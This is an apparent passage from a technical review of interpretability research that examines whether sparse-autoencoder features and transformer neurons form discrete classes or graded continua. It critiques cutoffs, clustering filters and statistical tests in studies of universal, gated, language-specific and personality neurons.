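Classes can exist even when few features match between SAEs. Two SAEs could split the same families of concepts into different features, while the families and the gaps between them stay the same. An adjusted Rand index calculated on matched features would miss this, and in the Llama example it would leave out 70 per cent of each dictionary. The researcher can instead search for classes in each dictionary separately, then compare the number of groups and the depth of the gaps across seeds and dictionary sizes,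 which doesn't require matching features.

### A peak of very rare features

Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each feature fired, on a logarithmic scale, and saw two peaks. In the dictionary they studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 features were dead, another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million tokens, and most of the rest fired far more often. The rare group makes up about 7 per cent of the live features, which is enough for a dip test to detect it if the gap between the groups is clear. But the team could interpret almost none of the rare features and suspected that they were an artefact of training.

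Later that year, Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found that nearly all the rare features had almost the same encoder direction, which made them near-copies of one detector. A second SAE with a different seed also had a group of rare features with that direction. The group therefore passes a test of stability between seeds, but that does not make it a class of concepts.

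Shared directions can also explain why the peak is narrow. If activity along the common direction is normally distributed and the copies' thresholds lie between 4.9 and 5.1 standard deviations above the mean, the copies' frequencies range only from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 6 million. The frequencies of ordinary features span several powers of ten.

These features may be a real class of SAE units, since they are separate from the rest in both frequency and direction. But the histogram counts one direction hundreds of times. Before looking for modes, a researcher can merge features with nearly parallel encoder vectors and check whether the second peak remains. Here, merging would leave one or a few rare features and no peak.

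### Three peaks in a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a dictionary shared by several layers or models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and used it to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Each feature has one activation $f_i$, computed from both models' activity, but separate decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ for the two models. The loss adds up both reconstruction errors and the penalty

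$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(|\mathbf{d}_i^A| + |\mathbf{d}_i^B|\right).$$

The relative decoder norm shows how strongly a feature belongs to model B:

$$r_i = \frac{|\mathbf{d}_i^B|}{|\mathbf{d}_i^A| + |\mathbf{d}_i^B|}.$$

A histogram of this ratio had three peaks, near 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggested three classes of feature: those found only in A, those shared by both models and those found only in B.

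Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the L1 penalty produces part of this pattern. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and described two ways in which a feature can wrongly appear to belong to only one model.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. The earlier formula for $p$ applies to each model separately, so if a concept's effect in the base model is weaker than $\lambda/2$, the base decoder vector shrinks to zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model also represents the concept.

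This effect alone can turn a continuum into three peaks. Suppose every concept has strength 1 in one model, and the concepts' strengths in the other model are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose also that each model is the stronger one for half of the concepts. Let $\lambda/2$ be 0.2, and divide the range of $r$ into 20 equal bins. The table gives the percentage of features in some of the bins.

| Relative decoder norm | True strengths | After shrinkage |
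|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 2.6 | 12.1 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 2.6 | 12.1 |

The ratios computed from the true strengths have a single peak in the middle. After shrinkage, a fifth of the features have a ratio of exactly 0 or 1, which creates the two outer peaks.

Minder's team calls the other problem latent decoupling. A concept that both models share can be represented by one feature with two decoder vectors, or by two features with one decoder vector each. The L1 penalty adds up the same norms in both cases, so it doesn't favour the shared feature. A concept that belongs in the middle of the histogram can therefore appear at both ends instead. BatchTopK limits the number of active features, so it favours the shared feature, which takes one place instead of two.

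To check suspected chat-only features, the team measured how much of each one was present in the base model. For a feature with chat decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$, they found the multiple $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_t |\mathbf{y}_t - \beta f_t \mathbf{d}|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the part of a model's activity at token $t$ that the feature could account for. If $\beta$ is near zero for the base model and large for the chat model, the feature is specific to the chat model. Many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed this check. A BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer of these false cases, and its remaining chat-only features included interpretable ones related to refusals and false information.

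Some features therefore seem to be specific to one model. It is still unclear whether they form a class, because a BatchTopK crosscoder also has a sparsity rule that could push weak effects to zero. It is better to test for a gap in the ratio of the two $\beta$ values than in the decoder norms, because the least-squares fit has no penalty.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Researchers often defend SAE features by showing that a language model can describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this argument on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

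- the trained model
- a version with every weight matrix, including the embeddings, replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- a version with the same replacement except in the embeddings and the output matrix
- the model as it was before training
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced the token embeddings with fresh noise at every token, so that a word had no consistent vector.

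For 100 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on the texts that activated the feature most. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were those where the feature was active. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. On smaller models, the random versions scored lower relative to the trained ones. This agrees with an earlier result from Bricken's team, whose scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

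Heap's team then measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. If $q_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \ln q_v.$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. The random models mostly had features for one or a few tokens, and these did not become more complex in later layers. Such features are easy to describe, which explains the high scores. Only the trained models also had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

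The random networks are a useful null model for classes. A histogram of entropy might have one peak near zero for single-token features and a second, higher-entropy peak for features that depend on meaning. The random networks also have many single-token features, so the peak near zero would not be evidence that training produced a class. The second peak would be more interesting, but Heap and colleagues did not test whether few features lie between that group and the rest. An interpretability score cannot be used to test this, because every feature in a continuum could have a clear description.

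### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov's team kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder vectors at random directions, so the SAE could learn only when to use them. In another, they fixed the encoder vectors, which largely determine which inputs activate each feature. In the soft-frozen version, they let the decoder vectors move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

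The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features per token on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a text's language. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
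|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Given descriptions of the soft-frozen features, a language model was 88 per cent accurate at predicting whether a text would activate them, compared with 90 per cent for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match trained SAEs and that good results on the usual metrics are not enough to show that features are meaningful.

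"Match" is too strong for some of these results. The headline comparisons use the best frozen version for each score, and no single version is best on all of them. Over three layers from two language models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per version, the remaining comparisons have little statistical power. But the gaps are often small, so a good score is weak evidence that the SAE found the model's own features.

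The scores are also weak evidence about clusters of directions. In the 2,304 dimensions of this residual stream, the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of only 0.02, so a frozen decoder contains no clusters. The soft-frozen vectors can move towards each other, but 1,000 features that start out perpendicular can reach an average cosine of only about 0.4. A fully trained SAE could form much tighter clusters, yet the soft-frozen version does about as well on causal editing and descriptions, so neither score depends much on whether such clusters exist.

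An SAE whose decoder is frozen at random directions can serve as a null model in a test for classes. If its features form the same groups, by frequency or by the texts that activate them, as those of an SAE with a learned decoder, learned directions cannot be the reason for the groups. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor, so training 99 null SAEs, enough for a p-value of 0.01, would take about 50 days on one A100.

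### An atlas of 270 parcels

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped SAE features into "parcels", by analogy with maps of the brain. Their main atlas covers Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features in each of 26 layers. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each sentence in many question-answering datasets, then clustered features with similar profiles of these averages. They report that the parcels are stable and meaningful units rather than arbitrary clusters.

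Before clustering, they removed many of the features. A feature had to be active in more than 3 per cent of the sentences, which excludes rare ones. If a sentence has 20 tokens and a feature fires independently on 1 token in 1,000, it is active in only about 2 per cent of sentences. Sun's team also removed unselective features, using the index

$$G(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}(|x|)^2}{\text{mean}(x^2)},$$

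where $x$ is the feature's activation profile. A feature that is equally active in a share $a$ of the sentences and silent in the rest has $G = 1 - a$. For Gemma 2 2B, the cutoff for this index was the 0.5 quantile, which removes the less selective half.

This second filter can create a gap. Suppose there are only two tasks, and the features respond to them with strengths $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where the angles $\theta$ are evenly spread from 0 to 90 degrees. The index is then

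$$G = \frac{1 - \sin 2\theta}{2},$$

which is lowest for features that respond equally to both tasks. Removing the less selective half deletes every feature between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. An even continuum becomes two groups with an empty stretch of 45 degrees between them. With many tasks the effect would be less extreme, but the filter still removes the features most likely to connect specialised groups.

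The clustering method is also biased towards grouping features from nearby layers. The penalty for assigning a feature to a parcel is one minus their cosine similarity, plus 0.01 times the feature's average distance in layers from the parcel's members. A feature 20 layers away from every member therefore gets an extra penalty of 0.2, the same as if its cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.6. If parcels tend to occupy neighbouring layers, this is partly a result of the method.

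To choose the number of parcels $k$, Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of 10 from 10 to 300 and kept the value with the highest combined score. The score is a weighted sum of the gap statistic (weight 0.4), a language model's rating of the parcel descriptions (0.3), and a measure of how rarely the descriptions duplicate one another (0.3). The team first rescaled each quantity to run from 0 to 1 over the candidate values of $k$. The highest score was 0.771, at 270 parcels.

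Descriptions therefore account for 60 per cent of the score. If both description terms were perfect at $k = 270$, the gap statistic would have to supply only 0.171 of its possible 0.4, which is 43 per cent of the way from its lowest to its highest value. The rescaling also discards information that could have pointed to a continuum, because it gives some $k$ the top gap score however small the differences are. A single cluster was not among the candidates. The peak is also close to the upper limit of the search, so the figure of 270 may partly reflect where the search stopped. Sun's team says that the ratings serve only to choose a level of detail and do not validate the atlas.

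Separate checks show that the parcels are useful, but not that they are discrete classes. The texts that most activated a parcel were more similar to each other than to those of other parcels (0.638 compared with 0.433). Descriptions of the parcels predicted which ones would be active on 40 held-out datasets better than a random clustering did, and strengthening a parcel shifted the model's answers towards its described function. Small regions of a continuum would pass all of these tests too, because neighbouring features respond to similar texts and have similar effects.

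The team also rebuilt the atlas with 16 combinations of settings for the dimension reduction and the number of clustering iterations, and reported that the parcels were stable. Every run used the same SAE features. A stronger test would rebuild the atlas from SAEs with other seeds and dictionary sizes, keep the unselective features, and measure how many features lie between neighbouring parcels.

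## Neuron classes reported in language models

Researchers define most of the neuron types they report in language models by applying a cutoff to a graded score. A cutoff can divide any population into groups, so the evidence for discrete classes has to come from how the neurons' scores are distributed around the cutoff, especially how many lie close to it.

### Universal neurons

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models trained from different random seeds learn the same neurons. They ran five GPT-2 models on the same 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four. Let $\rho_{im}$ be neuron $i$'s highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{im}$ its highest correlation with randomly rotated units of that model. The excess correlation is

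$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_m \left(\rho_{im} - \bar\rho_{im}\right).$$

They called a neuron universal if this score exceeded 0.5. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal, or 1.27 per cent (the paper gives 1.23). The share was 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160m but 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small, a difference that surprised the team.

The correlations are reproducible, since a neuron's best match in the most similar model exceeds its best match in the least similar one by only 0.049 on average, or by 0.105 among universal neurons. The comparison with rotated units also shows that not every set of axes would match equally well. But neither result shows that few neurons score close to 0.5.

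Universal neurons usually have large weights and a strongly negative input bias, and they fire rarely. The inputs to their nonlinearity have high skew and kurtosis, while those of other neurons usually have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution. This comparison splits neurons at a cutoff in excess correlation, so the two groups would differ in kurtosis in the same way even if kurtosis rose smoothly with excess correlation.

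After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, the team wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them into families. Each test measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activations is explained by a yes-or-no label, such as whether the token contains a digit. Unigram neurons respond to one word or part of a word. They include alphabet neurons, which respond to single letters. Other families respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature or a topic.

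This score is graded too, and it depends on how common the label is. Suppose a neuron's mean activation is ten standard deviations higher on labelled tokens than on other tokens. The label explains 90 per cent of the variance if it applies to one token in ten, but only 9 per cent if it applies to one in a thousand. A single cutoff for all labels would therefore favour families with common labels.

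Gurnee's team also sorted neurons by their effect on the model's output. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, and suppression neurons lower them. The effects of both types have high kurtosis across the vocabulary, but the skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. The team plotted the skew of neurons with a kurtosis above 10 in the last four layers.

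Two peaks in such a plot would be weak evidence for two classes, because the kurtosis filter can create them. Suppose each neuron's effects follow a gamma distribution or its mirror image, and the shapes vary smoothly from strong suppression to strong prediction. The kurtosis is then $3 + 1.5\,\text{skew}^2$, so the filter removes every neuron with a skew between about −2.2 and 2.2.

Entropy neurons change the model's uncertainty about the next token. The team found the first one because it combined a very large weight norm with the smallest direct effect on token scores of any neuron in the model. They compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding the 10% with the largest norms and the 10% with the least variable effects. This is a reasonable way to show that the neuron is unusual, but it leaves out the neurons most like it, which are needed to test whether the effect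 fades gradually across neurons.

### Types of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models with gated activations by comparing what each neuron reads with what it writes. They used the cosine between the linear input and output weights, and the absolute cosine between the gate and output weights, because the sign of the second cosine is uninformative (see the section on rotation). Applying a cutoff of 0.5 to these values gives six types.

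| Linear input–output cosine | Gate–output cosine above 0.5 | Gate–output cosine below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |

An enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it detects to the residual stream, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. Conditional enrichment and conditional depletion neurons do the same, but only when the gate detects a different direction. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, in an amount that depends on the linear input. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unlike either of the two it reads.

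In Llama-3.2-3B, about 75 per cent of neurons are classed as orthogonal output neurons, and more than 80 per cent of the rest are conditional enrichment neurons. In layers 7 to 11, only about half the neurons are classed as orthogonal output neurons. Depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers, and proportional change neurons appear both there and in the early-middle layers.

The word "orthogonal" is misleading for many of these neurons. In the 3,072 dimensions of this model's residual stream, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.018. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 still counts as orthogonal, although it is about 22 standard deviations from zero. Gerstner and Schütze call the boundary between the conditional and unconditional types "somewhat arbitrary" and find that neurons on either side often behave alike.

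The scatter plots are more informative than the counts. If orthogonal output were a class, its neurons should cluster around the origin, where both cosines are zero, but the plots show no such cluster. In most layers, the largest dense region lies above the origin, well short of a cosine of 1, and includes many neurons labelled orthogonal. Hardly any neurons lie at the prototypes of the other types either. Most lie between the prototypes, whereas six classes would produce clusters at them.

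A cutoff placed where many neurons lie also exaggerates gradual changes between layers. Suppose the cosines in one layer follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15. About 37 per cent of the neurons pass the cutoff of 0.5. If the whole distribution shifts up by only 0.1 in the next layer, about 63 per cent pass.

Some groups in the plots could still be classes. The last few layers of the Llama model have a second dense spot close to depletion, and OLMo models have one near conditional depletion. Running a dip test between the centres of two dense spots, and comparing the result with simulated graded data, would test this better than counting neurons on each side of 0.5.

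### Language-specific neurons

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested two rules for finding neurons specific to one of seven languages. The older rule, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), uses the share of tokens in each language on which a neuron's activation is positive. It scales these shares to add up to 1 and computes their entropy, which is low if one or two languages dominate.

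The new rule, as *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, uses the whole distribution of activations. For languages $k$ and $k'$, the overlap is

$$S_{kk'} = \int \min\left(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\right) dv,$$

where $p_k(v)$ is the density of the neuron's activation $v$ on text in language $k$. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for separate ones. The rule divides the seven languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. It then keeps the 1 per cent of neurons for which this overlap is lowest, and calls a neuron single-language if the smaller group contains one language.

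The two rules mostly select different neurons. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. It includes the average rise in the model's loss on Wikipedia text after the team replaced the selected neurons' activations with their averages from other languages.

| Selected by | Neurons | Rise in loss, target language | Rise in loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
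| Both rules | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| New rule only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |

Only 15 per cent of the neurons selected by at least one rule were selected by both. This overlap is far larger than the roughly 30 neurons expected if the rules selected independently from the model's 459,000, so the rules measure related properties. In SmolLM3-3B, the overlap is 14 per cent.

Much of the disagreement arises because LAPE treats all negative activations alike. The new rule found 188 English neurons, 70 per cent of which have a negative average activation on English text. LAPE tends to miss such neurons and found only 61 for English. For Chinese, LAPE found 715 neurons and the new rule only 27, because the new rule assigned most Chinese neurons to groups of several languages, usually Chinese and Japanese.

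These results are compatible with a discrete class, which could lie within the 989 shared neurons. Both cutoffs are percentiles, so each rule selects a fixed share of neurons even if the true class is much smaller. The results also show that a count of language-specific neurons means little without the rule and percentile used.

The team's control shows that the choice of neurons matters. They shifted the activations of random neurons from outside the selected sets, matching the number of neurons in each layer and the size of each neuron's shift in standard deviations. This raised the loss on the target language by only 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

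They also loosened the percentile cutoff and found that selectivity, the ratio of damage in the target languages to damage in the others, fell steadily. A graded ranking would produce this decline, but each looser set includes all the neurons from the stricter ones, so even a sharp drop between neighbouring neurons would appear gradual. Measuring the damage from separate bands, such as the first half per cent and the second, would show a sharp drop more clearly.

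The overlap coefficient measures separation between languages within a single neuron, not between groups of neurons. A neuron can have distinct activation ranges for English and French even if the degree of separation varies smoothly across the population.

### A cutoff sweep for personality neurons

Raising a cutoff in small steps can reveal a gap. If $n$ neurons have scores with density $f$, the number above a cutoff $c$ is

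$$N(c) = n\int_c^\infty f(u)\,du, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dN}{dc} = -n f(c).$$

As the cutoff rises, the number of neurons above it falls quickly where many neurons have values near the cutoff and stays constant where none do. If one class lay well above the rest, the count would plateau, because every cutoff in the gap would select nearly the same neurons.

In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons related to personality traits in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the model 1,000 prompts with a persona high in a trait and 1,000 with a persona low in it. For each neuron, they computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between its mean activations on the two sets of prompts divided by their pooled standard deviation. For openness, they counted how many of the 14,336 neurons in layer 12 had $|d|$ above each of three thresholds. The table compares these counts with those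 for two invented populations.

| Population | Above 0.5 | Above 0.8 | Above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, layer 12 | 8,584 | 5,799 | 4,363 |
| One normal curve centred on zero | 8,584 | 5,732 | 4,195 |
| Two classes | 4,372 | 4,363 | 4,361 |

The normal curve has a standard deviation of 0.95, chosen to match the first count. It then predicts the other two to within 4 per cent. In the two-class population, 4,363 neurons have effects around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the rest have effects around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The two-class count hardly changes across the three, whereas the real count falls by almost half.

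The real counts show no plateau, but three cutoffs are too few to rule one out. The 1,436 neurons between 0.8 and 1.0 could all lie below 0.85, which would leave an empty stretch up to 1.0. A small class could also lie far above the last cutoff, since 70 isolated neurons with a $d$ of 4 would add only 70 to each count. Using absolute values also merges neurons that activate more on high-trait prompts with those that activate more on low-trait ones, so neurons on one side can hide a gap on the other.

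A finer sweep would help, but measurement error limits how fine it can usefully be. With 1,000 independent prompts in each set, a $d$ of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05, which would make a gap much narrower than 0.1 hard to detect. The true error is probably larger, because the prompts reuse 80 persona descriptions for each direction of a trait.

The sweep gives a similar result for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where 12,694, 9,491 and 7,284 of 18,944 neurons pass. The count also depends on the trait. At a cutoff of 0.8 in the LLaMA layer, it ranges from 3,067 neurons for agreeableness to 5,799 for openness.

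Zheng and colleagues add a second cutoff that keeps only the 0.5 per cent of neurons with the largest raw difference in activation, so they edit about 72 neurons per layer instead of thousands. The chosen percentage almost entirely determines this number. For Qwen, they lower the first cutoff to 0.3 because they consider its activation differences weaker, although a larger share of Qwen's neurons passes all three cutoffs in the sweep.

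### Significance tests for single neurons

A cutoff set by a significance test may seem less arbitrary. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) presents such a test for neurons that respond to a single concept and applies it to TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data rather than text. The data were hospital records, and the concepts were diagnoses.

They first measured how much information each neuron's activation gives about each concept. For neuron $i$ and concept $j$, let $\hat p_{ij}$ be the share of neurons that give at least as much information about $j$ as neuron $i$ does. The neuron's surprisal and selectivity are

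$$s_{ij} = -\ln \hat p_{ij}, \qquad \text{sel}_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} s_{ic}},$$

where $C$ is the number of concepts. A selectivity of 1 means that the neuron stands out for only one concept.

If no neuron prefers any concept, which is the null hypothesis, the probability of a selectivity of at least $x$ is $(1-x)^{C-1}$. The test takes the smaller of this p-value and $\hat p_{ij}$, and multiplies it by $2NC$ to correct for two tests on each pair of $N$ neurons and $C$ concepts. Since $\hat p_{ij}$ is never below $1/N$, multiplying it by $2NC$ always gives more than 1, so only selectivity can make a result significant. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge this limitation.

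For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner tested the neuron with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity. The result was significant in two tasks, with a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital conditions and 0.62 for transport accidents. Most neurons were not selective. Knauer and Rodner warn that the test treats the scores as independent, although neurons share layers and diagnoses are related.

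Even a valid p-value would not show that selective neurons form a class. With 2,304 neurons and 20 concepts, the corrected p-value falls below 0.05 once selectivity reaches about 0.53. If selectivity varied smoothly from 0 to 0.8, the test would correctly select the neurons above that threshold, but those just below it would be almost identical to those just above.

The cutoff also rises with the number of neurons tested. With 98,304 neurons, it would be about 0.62, so a neuron with a selectivity of 0.58 would no longer be significant. Even a well-separated class would contain no significant neurons if its members all had a selectivity near 0.4.

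### The search for a gap between neurons

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied a dip test to the properties of transformer neurons, or to have compared a mixture model of them with a graded one. Researchers made other comparisons, but to answer different questions.

| Reported type | Comparison | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Universal neurons | Randomly rotated units | Arbitrary axes match across models equally well |
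| Gated neuron types | The same analysis in 12 models | The trend across layers is peculiar to one model |
| Language-specific neurons | Random neurons shifted equally far | Any shift of that size does the same damage |
| Selective neurons | Neurons with no preferred concept | The selectivity arose by chance |

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), which studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, comes closest to using a cutoff based on a gap. It places the cutoff for one neuron's activations at 1.0, where the density is lowest between two modes, one near 0.3 and the other above 1.5. Because these are one neuron's activations over many tokens, the modes separate kinds of token rather than kinds of neuron.

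Balogh then sorted 20 neurons into three tiers, partly by how often they fire on the 11.3 per cent of tokens above this cutoff. The rates are 90 to 100 per cent in the first tier, 35 to 88 in the second and 14 to 37 in the third, so the second and third tiers overlap and the first and second are only two percentage points apart.

The five neurons in the first tier also fire on nearly the same tokens, which is further evidence for that tier. For each pair, Balogh divided the number of tokens on which both neurons fire by the number on which at least one does. The highest ratio was 0.998, compared with 0.53 in a randomly initialised network and about 0.90 for two independent neurons that each fire on 95 per cent of tokens. But two independent neurons that each fire on 99.9 per cent of tokens would also reach 0.998, so the right baseline depends on how often the two neurons in the highest-scoring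 pair fire.

A companion study, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), compared some of the same neurons with random groups. Seven neurons that usually fire were mostly silent when an eighth neuron, which has two modes, was active. Exclusivity exceeded the 95.8 per cent used for comparison in 220 of 1,000 random groups with similar firing rates, so high exclusivity alone is no evidence that a group is special. A graded link between the seven neurons, the eighth neuron and the size of the layer's output was specific to the trained neurons. However, the researchers had searched for neurons whose firing differed most between two kinds of token, and the random draws did not repeat that search.

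*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, used five random seeds to repeat a search for the parts of each model that detect repeated sequences. In one model, 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons found in any run (36 per cent) appeared in at least four runs. In a second model, the share was 18 per cent. Attention heads were much more stable, at 83 and 82 per cent. The neurons' low stability could arise because many lie close to the cutoff for inclusion, but noise in the importance scores could also produce it. The test also concerned membership of a circuit, and neurons in the same circuit need not have similar properties.

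Some published figures for vision-language models do show how many neurons lie between types. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimated the probability that each of 352,226 neurons was visual, text, multimodal or unknown, based on the inputs that activate it most. Only 31 per cent had a probability above 80 per cent for any type, so many neurons scored as intermediate. The study then labelled every neuron with its most probable type, so the labels don't show which neurons were intermediate. For example, a neuron with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for the four types, in that order, would count as visual.

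Testing universal neurons for a gap would take little work, since the scores already exist. By the rough rule from the section on modes, the dip test needs a class of about 314 members among 98,304 neurons, and 1,253 passed the cutoff. Testing each layer separately, to avoid mistaking differences between layers for neuron types, would be harder. A layer has 4,096 neurons, so a class needs about 64 members, but an average layer has only 52 universal neurons. The researcher would have to choose an upper part of each layer's score range in advance and test only that part.

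### Thresholded types as useful descriptions

Neuron types can be useful even if they are not discrete classes. Gerstner and Schütze argue that their scheme covers every neuron, whereas the universal neuron families cover only 1 to 5 per cent. They also found the same broad trend in all 12 models, from enrichment in the early-middle layers towards depletion in the last ones. This finding holds whether or not the six types are classes, because the median cosine between linear input and output weights, which requires no cutoff, also goes from positive in the early-middle layers to negative in the last ones.

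Researchers can also use thresholded types to choose which neurons to alter. In Llama-3.1-8B, altering the single-language neurons identified by the language study's new rule lowered accuracy on a reading test by 4.94 points in the target language and changed it by only 0.02 points in the others. Altering LAPE's larger set of neurons lowered target-language accuracy by 2.75 points. A good ranking is enough for this purpose, because only the top-ranked neurons need to have a strong and specific effect.

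The personality study makes a similar case. Its method changes about 1,400 neurons per trait, while an earlier method changes about 20,000 for each direction of a trait. The earlier method lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by an average of 16 points when strengthening a trait and 41 when weakening one, compared with 10 and 5 points for the new method. However, Zheng and colleagues measured the new method's losses at an intervention strength that gave an average trait score of 8.02 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for the earlier method, so some of the advantage may come from a weaker intervention.

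Labels can also give a useful overview of a large set of findings. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) grouped neurons into communities at a chosen resolution and kept those that passed causal tests on at least ten new prompts. A language model then gave each community one of eight labels that the researchers had written. Completing common phrases accounted for 42.3 per cent of communities but 31.3 per cent of prompts, and formatting for 9.3 per cent of communities but 19.4 per cent of prompts. The shares therefore depend on whether the researchers count communities or prompts, and a different resolution could also change them.

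When a neuron type is defined for a practical purpose, that purpose can determine the cutoff. Zheng's team varied the share of neurons they edited at a fixed intervention strength. Editing 0.1 per cent gave an average trait score of 7.55 and a fluency score of 9.90. Editing 0.5 per cent gave 8.59 and 9.33, and editing 3 per cent gave 8.68 and 7.78. The team chose 0.5 per cent because editing 3 per cent made the text much less fluent for almost no gain in the trait. That is a good reason for a cutoff even if there is no gap between the neurons on either side of it.
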